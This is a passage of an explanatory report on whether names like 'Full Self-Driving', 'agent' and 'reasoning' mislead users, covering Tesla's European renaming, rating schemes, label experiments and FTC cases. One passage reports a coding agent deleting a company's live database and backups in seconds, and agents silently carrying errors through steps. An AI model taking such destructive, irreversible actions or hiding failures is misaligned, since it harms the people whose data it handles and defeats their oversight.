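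In August 2025 the ministry and China's market regulator published a draft notice that would bar names and advertisements from suggesting to consumers that they could treat a combined driver assistance system as an automated one. In September the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for combined driver assistance systems, which it proposed to apply from 2027. The standard would address problems that renaming a system does not, because it would regulate the product itself, including how the car checks that the driver is paying attention.

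Tesla has changed its Chinese name several times. Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China* gives this sequence for the mainland:

- "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving"
- "Intelligent Assisted Driving", without the letters "FSD"
- "Tesla Assisted Driving", from May 2026

The last change removed the word "intelligent", which resembles the "smart driving" language the ministry had objected to. Electrek believes Tesla was trying to avoid attention from regulators. That is plausible, but there seems to be no published order requiring any of the three names.

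When Tesla adopted the new name in mainland China, it still sold the system as "Full Self-Driving" on its English-language site for Hong Kong, which has its own traffic laws. The Chinese-language version of that site called it a "fully automatic driving function". Evidently, Tesla could describe the system more modestly but did so only where it had a reason to.

### How approval gave European governments leverage

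American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators check them after they go on sale. In Europe, a company must first get type approval (official permission for a vehicle or system design), so a government can object to a product's name before the product goes on sale.

UN Regulation 171, which European authorities use to approve "driver control assistance systems", forbids manufacturers from describing such a system in a way that would mislead customers about its abilities, limits or level of automation. It has no list of banned names, so an approval authority must judge each description for itself.

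In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first to approve Tesla's system, after testing it for more than a year and a half. It approved the system under the name "FSD Supervised" and stated in its announcement, "A vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving." Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road and be able to take over at once. According to the RDW, sensors check both requirements, and reading a newspaper at the wheel is neither permitted nor possible.

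The Dutch authority's announcement clearly stated that the system called "Full Self-Driving" was not self-driving, but it did not explain how the name met the rule on misleading descriptions. The authority may have thought that the word "Supervised" was enough.

That approval was valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries could recognize it individually, but Tesla needs a favorable vote in a committee of national governments for approval across the whole bloc. Regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway asked whether the name "Full Self-Driving" could mislead drivers even with "Supervised" attached, according to EVMagz, an electric-car magazine citing Reuters. They were also worried about speeding and icy roads.

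Germany's position mattered more because of the way the votes count. Approval takes at least 15 of the 27 member states, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has about 83.6 million people and France about 68.7 million, out of roughly 450 million:

(83.6 + 68.7) ÷ 450 ≈ 34%.

If Germany and France had both refused, Tesla's supporters could have represented at most 66% of the EU's population, barely above the threshold. EU rules also require at least four countries to block a decision, so they would have needed two allies. Sweden and Finland, with about 16 million people between them, would have been enough to block it.

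### The German agreement and the new name

Musk spoke to the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, on September 9, 2026. *Teslas Fahrassistent* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the conversation became public only in late October, when the ministry answered a question from parliament. On October 6 the ministry announced that the two sides had reached an agreement and that Bilger would support prompt approval across Europe.

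The main terms of the agreement were that drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, that they would remain fully responsible for driving safely, and that Tesla would change the name. The ministry said Tesla itself had offered "Assisted Driving", the news agency dpa reported in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *„Assisted Driving“*. Herger (2026), in *Deutschland einigt sich mit Tesla und will FSD zeitnah genehmigen*, says the ministry demanded a new name so that owners would not mistake the system for a Level 4 car, and Tesla proposed this one. Bilger called the old name "somewhat misleading", according to TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*.

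Within days Tesla had put the new name on its European websites. Carscoops' *Tesla Drops ‘Full Self-Driving’ Name For ‘Assisted Driving’ In Europe* noted that Tesla also changed its online owner's manuals. In Germany the old name had been "Voll-Selbstständiges Fahren (Überwacht)", a literal translation of the English. The change reached Britain too, TechRadar reported, although Britain has no vote in the EU committee and its own offences were not yet in force.

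Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) attributed the change to Tesla's wish for approval. The timing supports that explanation. Critics had complained about the name for years, but Tesla dropped it a month after the call with Bilger. It kept the name in the United States, where it didn't need such a vote.

### Where the EU decision stands

The EU committee has not yet voted on Tesla's system. It discussed the system at two meetings, and the next meeting moved from December 1 to December 7 and then to December 15. The December 15 agenda is the first to mention a possible vote (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). Before the meeting, the European Commission confirmed that Tesla would have to make further safety changes (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

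Tesla's chances of getting EU authorization for its assisted-driving system improved on December 4, when France announced that it would vote in favor. France had earlier said it would oppose the system in its existing form, mainly because of speeding and weak driver monitoring. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), Tesla had since tightened the monitoring and reduced how far the system can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. An EU vote against the system would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

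The vote could also affect other carmakers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, explains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that if the committee grants Tesla the exemption it is seeking for new technology, the Commission must immediately begin adapting the general rules by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private, where outside groups cannot ask questions or present evidence.

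No authority published a test of the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" before Germany accepted it, and no judge considered whether the old name had broken the law. Germany obtained a better name through negotiation, but the agreement gives other carmakers little guidance about which names are acceptable. It is also unclear what would stop Tesla from choosing a bolder name after the vote, apart from the general ban on misleading descriptions, and the Dutch approved the old name under that ban.

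Changing the name also costs the company little, while better driver monitoring may annoy its customers. It would be a mistake for regulators to accept a new name instead of better monitoring. In this case they got both, along with the lower speed limit.

### Euro NCAP's ratings

Euro NCAP, a consumer testing program supported by several governments, rates the safety of new cars in Europe. It cannot ban a driver-assistance system's name, but it can lower a car's score because of the name.

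Euro NCAP's 2020 grading of driver assistance had three parts. "Vehicle assistance" measured how well the system controlled speed and steering, and "safety backup" measured what the car did in an emergency. "Driver engagement" covered driver monitoring, how well the car shared the steering with the driver, and the information given to customers, including the system's name. Only the lower of the vehicle assistance and driver engagement scores counted toward the total, so a company couldn't make up for a misleading name or poor driver monitoring by building a more capable system.

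The Tesla Model 3 shows how much this rule mattered. It scored 87 for vehicle assistance, 36 for driver engagement and 95 for safety backup:

- Actual total: 36 + 95 = 131
- Total if driver engagement had matched vehicle assistance: 87 + 95 = 182

The second total would have been the highest in the test. Instead, Euro NCAP graded the Model 3 "Moderate" and said the name "Autopilot" was inappropriate because it suggested full automation. The name was only one of several reasons for the low engagement score, so Tesla could not have gained 51 points by changing the name alone.

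Tesla kept "Autopilot" after this result, but criticism from Euro NCAP may have influenced the company once before. In 2018, Tesla removed the "Full Self-Driving Capability" option from its UK website after Euro NCAP called it misleading, as Page noted. Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing center that works with Euro NCAP, told Page that drivers gradually hand over too much control, and that this process begins when companies market the "self-driving" experience to them.

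Scoring has an advantage over a ban because it can rate a name as better or worse, not just legal or illegal. Its influence depends on whether buyers look at the rating and whether the company cares about it.

### What US federal agencies can do

No US federal agency approves the names of driver assistance systems before they go on sale. NHTSA can require recalls for defects, but federal law defines these in terms of a vehicle's performance, construction, components and materials, and a name doesn't fit easily into any of those categories. NHTSA could argue that a misleading name makes a weak monitoring system more dangerous, but the recall it was reviewing when it criticized the name "Autopilot" in 2024 had left that name in place.

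NHTSA can also put informal pressure on a company. In May 2024 it told Tesla that some of its social media posts presented "Full Self-Driving" as if it were a robotaxi, which conflicted with the instruction that drivers must supervise it, and asked the company to reconsider its messages. Tesla could ignore this request, as it ignored the German minister's in 2016.

The FTC has clearer authority, because it can treat a misleading product name as deceptive advertising. Two consumer groups asked it to investigate "Autopilot" in 2018, and two senators made a similar request about Tesla's marketing in 2021. The FTC does not seem to have brought a case over the name of any driver-assistance system, and Congress does not seem to have passed a national version of California's law on these names.

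### Comparing the tools

| Tool and main case | Time taken | What the authority must show | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit: Germany, "Autopilot" | Five years from the minister's letter to the appeal ruling, which Tesla won | That the marketing misleads customers | One company in one country |
| Agency order: France, 2025 | Four months to comply, after a long investigation | That the agency's finding of deception would survive a court challenge | One company in one country |
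| Protected terms: UK | More than two years since the Act, and not yet in force | That a business used a listed word without authorization | Every company in Great Britain |
| Advertising rules: China, 2025 | Less than three weeks from crash to instruction | That an advertisement used restricted wording | Every carmaker on the mainland |
| Approval: EU, 2026 | One month from the call with Germany's minister to the renaming | Nothing specific about the name, if enough countries can withhold their votes | One product across Europe |
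| Rating: Euro NCAP | As long as one round of tests | The testers' own judgment | The models tested, with no power to compel |

Approval was fast because Tesla lost potential sales every month it waited. Delay helped the company in the German lawsuit, since it kept using "Autopilot" throughout the case. A regulator has less leverage once it has approved a system, and little over names already on the market. Regulators could still use this leverage with other companies. Ford used the same exemption procedure for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system, according to the RDW.

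Acting quickly also gives less protection to a company whose name is accurate. A minister can object to a name without evidence, whereas a court has to give reasons and the losing side can appeal. "Full Self-Driving" was an easy case because surveys already showed that many people misunderstood it. A minister could easily misjudge an ambiguous name such as "Super Cruise", which led people to underestimate the system when they heard the name alone.

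Once a list of protected terms exists, regulators could enforce it fairly quickly, and companies would know clearly which terms are restricted. A general ban on misleading descriptions would still be needed for names not on the list. Britain's Act contains both, so it is the most complete of these approaches on paper, though nobody can yet say how well it works.

### What changed when the name changed

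Tesla replaced the name on its European websites and in its manuals but reportedly kept much of the sales text around it. The AutonoDrive experiment could not separate the effect of a name from that of the accompanying materials, so changing the name alone may have little effect.

European drivers will also keep hearing the old name in videos and news reports from the United States. They can't tell from the name "Assisted Driving" whether they may take their hands off the wheel, because it could describe either an ordinary lane-keeping system or Tesla's far more capable one. But the new name does remove the explicit claim that the car drives itself, and drivers no longer have to reconcile "Full Self-Driving" with "Supervised".

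A before-and-after comparison of European drivers will be hard to interpret, because Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring and cut the permitted speed at about the same time. If drivers looked at the road more in November than in September, the stricter monitoring would be the more likely reason.

The Netherlands has the best data, since people there used Tesla's system under its old name for about six months, longer than in most other countries that have approved it. In Germany and France, if approval comes in December, the first users will see only the new name. The Dutch authority, RDW, has required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. By about June 2026, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven some 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents".

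That record is reassuring, but it reveals little about whether drivers were supervising the car. Suppose that ordinary traffic causes five deaths per billion kilometres. The expected number of deaths over the same distance would be

5 × 24 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.12,

so even drivers with no assistance at all would probably have had none. Attention warnings are far more common than serious crashes, and the number of warnings per 1,000 kilometres would reveal a change in behavior much sooner. The Dutch authority does not seem to have published that figure for any month.

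A randomized survey like the one by IIHS, comparing the old name with the new one, would separate the effect of the name from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Neither Tesla nor any of the governments involved seems to have published one, although it would cost much less than a year and a half of road tests.

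## Do "AI", "agent" and "reasoning" labels make people rely more on chatbots?

Labels can change what people think of AI software, but nobody seems to have shown that words like "agent" or "reasoning" make people check its work less. Labels also have mixed effects on trust. In one experiment, people rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than an "algorithm", but in a second experiment by the same researchers, different participants trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm" to judge an employee. The evidence is weaker than it is for cars because most of the experiments recorded opinions of a product and didn't test whether people would accept its mistakes.

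### What the words claim

Calling a product an "agent" implies that it can act on its own. A chatbot can suggest a flight, while an agent can choose one, book it and pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people want to hand over to AI, distinguishes delegating a whole task from taking advice, because an agent may also plan and carry out actions. People still decide what happens when they take advice, but when they delegate they may find out only afterwards.

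The name "Copilot" implies that the software shares the work with the user. Like "Autopilot", the word comes from aviation, where an airliner's copilot is a qualified pilot who checks the captain's work and can land the plane alone. Users of a software copilot have to check its output themselves. For example, GitHub Copilot, which writes code for programmers, has reproduced open-source code without telling users about the license requirements, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways agents fail their users.

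The label "reasoning" is a claim about how a model reaches its answers. A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its final answer, and many chatbots show some of this text, or a summary of it, under a heading such as "Thinking".

"AI" is the vaguest of these labels. Companies use it for everything from spam filters to systems that write software, so buyers can learn little from it about what a product can do and nothing about how much supervision it needs.

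### Are the labels accurate?

Some companies sell ordinary chatbots or fixed scripts as "agents", which critics call "agent washing". A customer service bot that only follows a prewritten decision tree does not choose its own steps, so it does not deserve the name. McDermott's remedy of setting the name aside works well here, especially if the buyer also asks what happens when one of the product's steps fails.

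"Agent" now fairly describes what the best products can do. In 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They plan the work, write and run the code, and fix many of their own errors.

The main objection to the label "reasoning" is that the text a model displays may not reflect how it reached its answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of different ways to display this text, does not treat it as a faithful record of the model's internal computation. If the text leaves out what determined the answer, a user could read all of it, find no fault and still miss a mistake in the answer.

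That is a good reason to distrust the display, but it does not show that the models can't reason. In 2025 researchers argued about whether such models reasoned or only imitated reasoning. That dispute is now mostly of historical interest, because AI has since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and a computer-checked proof is correct however the model found it. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check, so they still have to judge the answers themselves.

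Both words are less helpful about supervision. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the task takes 50 steps. If one wrong step spoils the result and the agent never catches its own errors, its chance of success is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

With 99.9% accuracy on each step, the chance of finishing a long task without an error rises to about 0.95. Real agents catch many of their errors, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed. But even an agent that finishes 19 long tasks out of 20 needs someone to check its work if a failure could do serious damage.

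Checking the end result can also come too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes agents that carry an error through several steps without showing the user any sign of failure. In one case, a coding agent made by Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

"Agent" and "reasoning" therefore fairly describe what the strongest models can do, but not every product that uses the words. Users can't tell from either word how much they need to check. "Copilot" is a better guide to supervision because it implies that a person is in charge.

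### Does the word "AI" raise trust?

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) is the closest software equivalent of the IIHS name survey. In its first experiment, 397 people each rated what came to mind when they saw one of ten randomly assigned terms. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 out of 5 for competence and "algorithm" 3.74, a statistically significant difference. But "computer" scored 4.23, so a term does not have to sound advanced to suggest competence.

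The second experiment tested trust in a specific situation by having another 622 people read about a worker named Chris. In the story, a system either told Chris which machine part to check or evaluated Chris's performance from recordings of customer calls. The researchers changed only the system's name, except that some participants read about a human manager instead. The table combines the results of both experiments.

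| Term | Competence (1 to 5) | Trust to evaluate an employee (1 to 7) | Trust to assign maintenance work (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | not rated | 4.61 | 5.38 |

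People trusted "artificial intelligence" least for evaluating an employee. Trust was about 0.5 standard deviations lower than for "algorithm" and nearly one standard deviation lower than for "sophisticated statistical model", which is a large effect for a change of name. Yet "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest competence score of these terms, so people may see AI as powerful and still not want it to judge them.

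The job a system did affected trust more than its name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher when it assigned maintenance work than when it did the other job. "Sophisticated statistical model" was the least trusted of the systems for maintenance work, though it was the most trusted for the other job. No term was the most trusted for both jobs, so a regulator could not draw up a list of words that always inflate trust.

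The effects also depended on the question. In the first experiment, people rated whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather, and the term made no significant difference. In the second, seven questions about the fairness of the procedure also showed no effect of the term. Only 40 to 48 people read each story with each term, and a single question measured trust. Langer and colleagues collected these answers before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, at a time when few people had used anything like today's chatbots.

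The label "AI" can also lower trust in content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts whose images were sometimes labeled as AI-generated. As intended, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims. They also made people less likely to believe true claims that came with a labeled image, and more likely to believe false claims that came with a human-made one.

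These labels describe how someone made an image, not what a product can do. Still, people seem to have used them to judge whether the claim was true, which the labels could not indicate. A user could make the same mistake with a product name by relying on one word in it instead of checking the answer.

### Descriptions that make software sound human

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust a product more when its description says it "knows" and "decides" rather than processes data. The study showed 954 people pairs of imaginary products, drawn from a set of eight, such as two tutoring apps or two drone systems. In each pair, one product was randomly assigned a human-like description and the other a plain one. Participants answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which they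 thought would give better results.

For their own use, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51.0%. If each choice counts as independent, a rough 95% interval is

0.510 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 4,985) ≈ 0.496 to 0.524.

The true interval is somewhat different because most people made eight choices each. Even so, human-like wording probably had little effect on average.

Preferences varied somewhat by product. In the first round, people chose the versions with words about thinking, such as "know" and "decide", 56.5% of the time for recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second round, the researchers moved those words to tutoring and shopping apps, and the figure fell to 49.8%. People still preferred the human-like versions of the recommendation systems and assistants, which were now described with words about independent action, such as "monitor" and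 "choose". The kind of product may therefore have mattered more than the kind of word.

The same words about independent action attracted about 47% of choices for vehicles and drones, compared with about 55% for recommendation systems and assistants. People may like independence in software that suggests a film but not in a machine that could injure them. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing "agent", and it gives no reason to expect the word to raise trust in every product.

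Respondents had to choose, and some explained that they had picked "the lesser of two evils". Nobody used the products, so the results are better evidence of how appealing a description is than of what would happen after a week of use.

### A toddler or a trained professional?

Ambitious descriptions attract users but can disappoint them later. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked people to plan a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. Trained customer service workers actually typed the replies, without knowing which description each person had read. In the first experiment, which included 140 people in its analysis, some read that the bot was modeled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", others on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a control group read no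 comparison.

A separate group of 80 people each read one of the four descriptions without using the bot and rated how willing they were to try it. All the ratings in the table are out of 5.

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it, without having used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected ease and usefulness, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease and usefulness, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
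| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The effects are large. Modest descriptions raised willingness to keep using the bot by about 0.7 standard deviations, but ambitious ones raised willingness to try it by about 1.4. A company that needs new customers therefore has a strong reason to choose the ambitious description, even if some of those customers leave.

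A modest description may help only when it is as extreme as "toddler", which few companies would use to sell a travel assistant. In a follow-up with 120 people and five descriptions, "toddler" scored 4.42 for continued use and "trained professional" scored 3.35. The four descriptions ranging from "middle schooler" to "trained professional" did not differ significantly from one another.

The pattern resembles Beggiato's driving experiment, in which people who had read an idealized description of adaptive cruise control trusted it least in the end. In both cases, users could see where the system fell short. The travel bot, for example, told them when it lacked information. Users may not think less of a chatbot that gives a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose, because they first have to notice the error.

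The experiment also found no significant difference in the kinds of words people used in the chats. A description can therefore affect what people think of a conversation without obviously changing what they say in it, although the task was short and left little room for variation.

### Can a description change what people see in a chatbot?

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, a 2023 paper by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues, tested the effect of beliefs about a chatbot's motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers recruited 310 people to talk for about half an hour with a chatbot offering mental health support. Everyone used the same chatbot, but beforehand each person read either that the chatbot cared about users, that it had no motives, or that it would try to deceive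 them.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), about half the participants talked to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and the rest to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The paper's supplement gives the participants' average trust ratings on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Chatbot | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
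|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (160 people) | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| ELIZA (150 people) | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

With GPT-3, the gap between the "caring" and "manipulative" descriptions was about 0.8 standard deviations. With ELIZA, the descriptions made no significant difference. ELIZA users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense, which the descriptions could not hide. A flattering label may therefore influence users more when the product is good, because they see fewer obvious errors that contradict the label.

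MIT News reports that 88% of people who were told the chatbot was caring believed this, compared with 44% of those who were told it was manipulative. People seem to have accepted a favorable description of the chatbot more readily than an unfavorable one, so a warning may not undo the effect of an optimistic name.

The university's account also says that conversations grew more positive when users believed the chatbot was caring. The supplement only partly supports this. Among people who thought GPT-3 was caring, the users' messages showed no significant trend, and the chatbot's messages became significantly more positive on only one of two measures. Among those who thought it was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative. Because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, unpleasant replies may have caused some of the suspicion.

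Pattie Maes, the experiment's senior researcher, said that "even the name that we give it" can have an enormous impact. The experiment did not vary the name, and its statements described the AI's motives, not its ability. But it shows that a short description can affect trust, which makes it plausible that a name can too.

### Expecting help from an AI that does not exist

People may expect AI to help even after reading that it won't. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They did the task once with an AI supposedly adjusting it to their stress levels and once with the AI supposedly off, but there was no AI in either case. Half had read that the system improved performance, and the rest had read that it was unreliable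 and made performance worse.

Both groups expected the AI to help. Averaged over estimates from before and after the task, people put their scores at about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Their accuracy really was slightly higher when they thought the AI was on, at 90.1% compared with 89.4%, but that is only

0.0072 × 200 ≈ 1.4 extra correct answers.

They also responded about 7 milliseconds faster. Whether they had read good or bad things about the system made no significant difference to accuracy or speed.

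In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description. Even those who had to pass a test on its content still expected the AI to make them faster, although they no longer expected it to help them give more correct answers.

These results fit the idea that people have high expectations of anything called AI, but they don't isolate the effect of the word. Kloft and colleagues compared an imaginary AI with no AI, so they couldn't tell whether an imaginary "computer program" would have had the same effect. The experiment also measured performance rather than reliance, because the AI gave no advice that participants could wrongly accept.

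### Showing more features and showing the "thinking"

A product can also suggest ability through what it displays. In a July 2026 study, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion about vaccines with an "AI Assistant" panel beside it. The panel only summarized the post for some users, while for others it also listed topics and checked facts. About half of each group also saw a short explanation headed "Why this analysis".

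People who saw three functions rated the assistant as able to do more things, with a standardized effect of 0.40. The effect on how intelligent it seemed was 0.13, which was not significant after correcting for testing many outcomes. None of the three kinds of trust the researchers measured rose reliably. They chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

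The explanation did not make the assistant seem more intelligent (−0.02). Afterwards, a quarter of the people who saw it said the assistant had given no explanation, so some may not have read it. Participants also judged the panel after a single viewing. People who use a chatbot's reasoning mode every day may respond differently to its visible text, especially while waiting for an answer.

Longer displays of reasoning can improve or worsen people's judgment. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reviews earlier studies of these effects. In one, highlighted reasoning helped people recognize right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive. In another, people thought more highly of the system but performed no better. These results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made people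 rely more on a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

Even a small visual sign of thinking may influence users. *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of visible thinking in chatbots, describes an earlier experiment in which a brain icon, combined with phrases such as "I believe that", made users feel more strongly that the chatbot had behaved as they expected. The icon and phrases appeared together, so either could have caused this effect. The finding also doesn't show that users became more likely to accept wrong answers.

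All of these studies tested displays, not the word "reasoning". A company could show the same text under the plain heading "Notes", or sell a "reasoning" mode that shows no text at all. To find the effect of the name, researchers would have to give people the same answers and displays and change only the heading.

### Do people who trust an agent stop checking it?

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring reliance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to flawed reasoning, warns that trust and reliance may diverge. In the earlier experiment with a flattering chatbot, for example, explicit warning banners lowered trust slightly but had no clear effect on how people judged their own disputes.

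*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded both participants' trust in an AI system and their choices about delegating to it. Across 392 trials, participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7%, rejected its help in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. People who trusted the system more tended to delegate more readily (rank correlation 0.52). But participants still kept control in 172 of the about 217 trials (79%) in which they rated their trust as high.

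A label could therefore make people trust an agent more while most of them kept checking its work. Only three trials combined low trust with full delegation. Trust seems nearly necessary for letting an agent work unchecked, but it is not enough by itself.

These were choices about what people intended to do, and checking takes little effort in an experiment. At work, an agent may ask for permission many times a day. If it makes 50 requests a day and one in 500 would cause harm, the user would see a harmful request about once every ten working days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. As with the drivers who borrowed a Volvo for a month, long experience without trouble could make people less careful, whatever the product is called.

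Counting approvals would not measure how carefully people check, because a user who reads a command before clicking "allow" leaves the same record as one who clicks without looking. Users who turn off permission requests are easier to identify, but they are not necessarily relying on the agent too much. A programmer who lets an agent work freely on a copy of some files and then reviews the changes may be supervising it well.

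People also have more to check when they use an agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user must judge whether it should have acted at all and whether it did the job correctly. It also cites research in which people easily misjudged agents whose plans looked plausible but contained subtle errors. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* describes a study of 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both trust and results, and neither paper's findings depend on what the product is called.

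A direct test of the names would be simple. Researchers could give everyone the same software, call it an "agent" for half of them and an "assistant" for the rest, plant some errors, and count how many each group let through. If the word "agent" raised the share of users who missed an error from 20% to 25%, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference would be about

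(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The total of nearly 2,200 people assumes one error per person, and giving each person several errors to find would reduce it. That is more people than in any of the experiments described here, but they could all take part online. No published study seems to have run this kind of experiment on "agent", "copilot" or "reasoning".

### How far do the lessons from driving apply?

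Supervising a chatbot differs from supervising a car, and supervising an agent has some of the difficulties of both.

| | Level 2 car | Chatbot that answers questions | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user can notice an error | At once, if watching the road | After checking the answer, or never | Often only after several more steps |
| What an error can cost | Injury or death on any trip | From nothing to serious harm, depending on how the user acts on the answer | From a wasted minute to lost money or data |
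| Time to step in | Seconds | As long as the user likes before acting on the answer | None, unless the agent waits for approval |
| Speed of improvement | Software updates, within the limits of the car's equipment | New models within months | New models within months, often with new tools |

The evidence on drivers' slow reactions applies poorly to ordinary chatbots because their users have time to check the output. They can look up a legal citation before filing a document, whereas a driver can't stop to check whether the car has detected a truck. The evidence applies better to agents, although a company can make an agent wait for permission before it does anything irreversible. Requiring approval for every turn of a car's steering wheel would be impractical.

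Drivers usually get clearer feedback than software users. An attentive driver notices when a car drifts out of its lane, but a false date in a summary looks like a true one. Some failures leave no sign that a user would recognize. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* notes that when agents negotiated with each other in experiments, people represented by weaker models could end up with consistently worse deals. A shopper whose agent paid too much may still be satisfied with it. If experience corrects false beliefs only when users notice failures, the false belief a misleading label creates could last longer for software than for a car.

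However, many chatbot tasks have lower stakes than driving a Level 2 car, where looking away for ten seconds is dangerous on any trip. Someone who accepts a reworded email after a quick glance is not necessarily relying on the software too much, because a mistake would do little harm and checking takes time. The same label can therefore be harmless when a user wants party ideas but dangerous when the user gives the software access to a bank account.

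AI is improving so quickly that both labels and experiments go out of date. A person who tried a weak "agent" in 2024 may expect too little from one in 2026, while a buyer who has read about the best models may expect too much from a simple script sold as an "agent". The toddler experiment and the work on the labels "AI" and "algorithm" came before modern chatbots, and the study of caring and manipulative chatbots used GPT-3. Their findings about how expectations work may well hold up longer than their exact numbers.

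Better models can also make supervision harder, because the evidence from driving suggests that people watch less closely as failures become rarer. A model that improves every few months keeps giving them more reason to relax. Safeguards such as automatic backups and a pause before an agent deletes data would help even users who had stopped reading the approval requests, whether the company called the product an "agent" or an "assistant".

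## How has consumer law been applied to claims about AI software?

Authorities have applied ordinary consumer law more to specific claims about AI software, such as an accuracy rate or a promise to replace staff, than to product names. The FTC has acted against the makers of a "robot lawyer" that the company had not tested against a human lawyer, a text detector that was far less accurate than advertised, and a sales "agent" that often could not place a call. All three companies settled, so no court decided what the companies' words meant.

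None of these cases decided whether "agent" or "reasoning" is misleading by itself. Some US states have gone further in health care, passing laws that bar AI products from using the titles of licensed professionals or from offering therapy.

### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". For $36 every two months, subscribers could ask its chatbot to draft contracts, challenge parking tickets or prepare a lawsuit for small claims court. The company promised "ironclad" demand letters and said customers could sue anyone at the press of a button.

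The product did much less than a lawyer would. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in January 2025, the chatbot asked a customer suing over an assault only for a short phrase about the incident. It then produced a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. If the customer added a question or concern, the chatbot gave an irrelevant reply about editing their profile. The website also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young people.

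The FTC's main charge was that DoNotPay had no evidence for its claim. Its employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and it had hired no lawyers to do so. American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC didn't have to measure how often the letters failed. Subscribers had complained, though, that some were unfit for use.

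The FTC had to show that DoNotPay's advertising made a factual claim. The phrase "robot lawyer" alone might have passed as a joke, but the company also promised documents tailored to each customer's case and told people that using its "expertise" was easier than suing on their own, which made the phrase harder to dismiss as puffery.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, DoNotPay may not claim that its product works like a human lawyer, or like any other professional, without reliable evidence. The order lasts at least 20 years. The company also had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 and pay $193,000, without admitting or denying the charges. At $36 every two months, that equals

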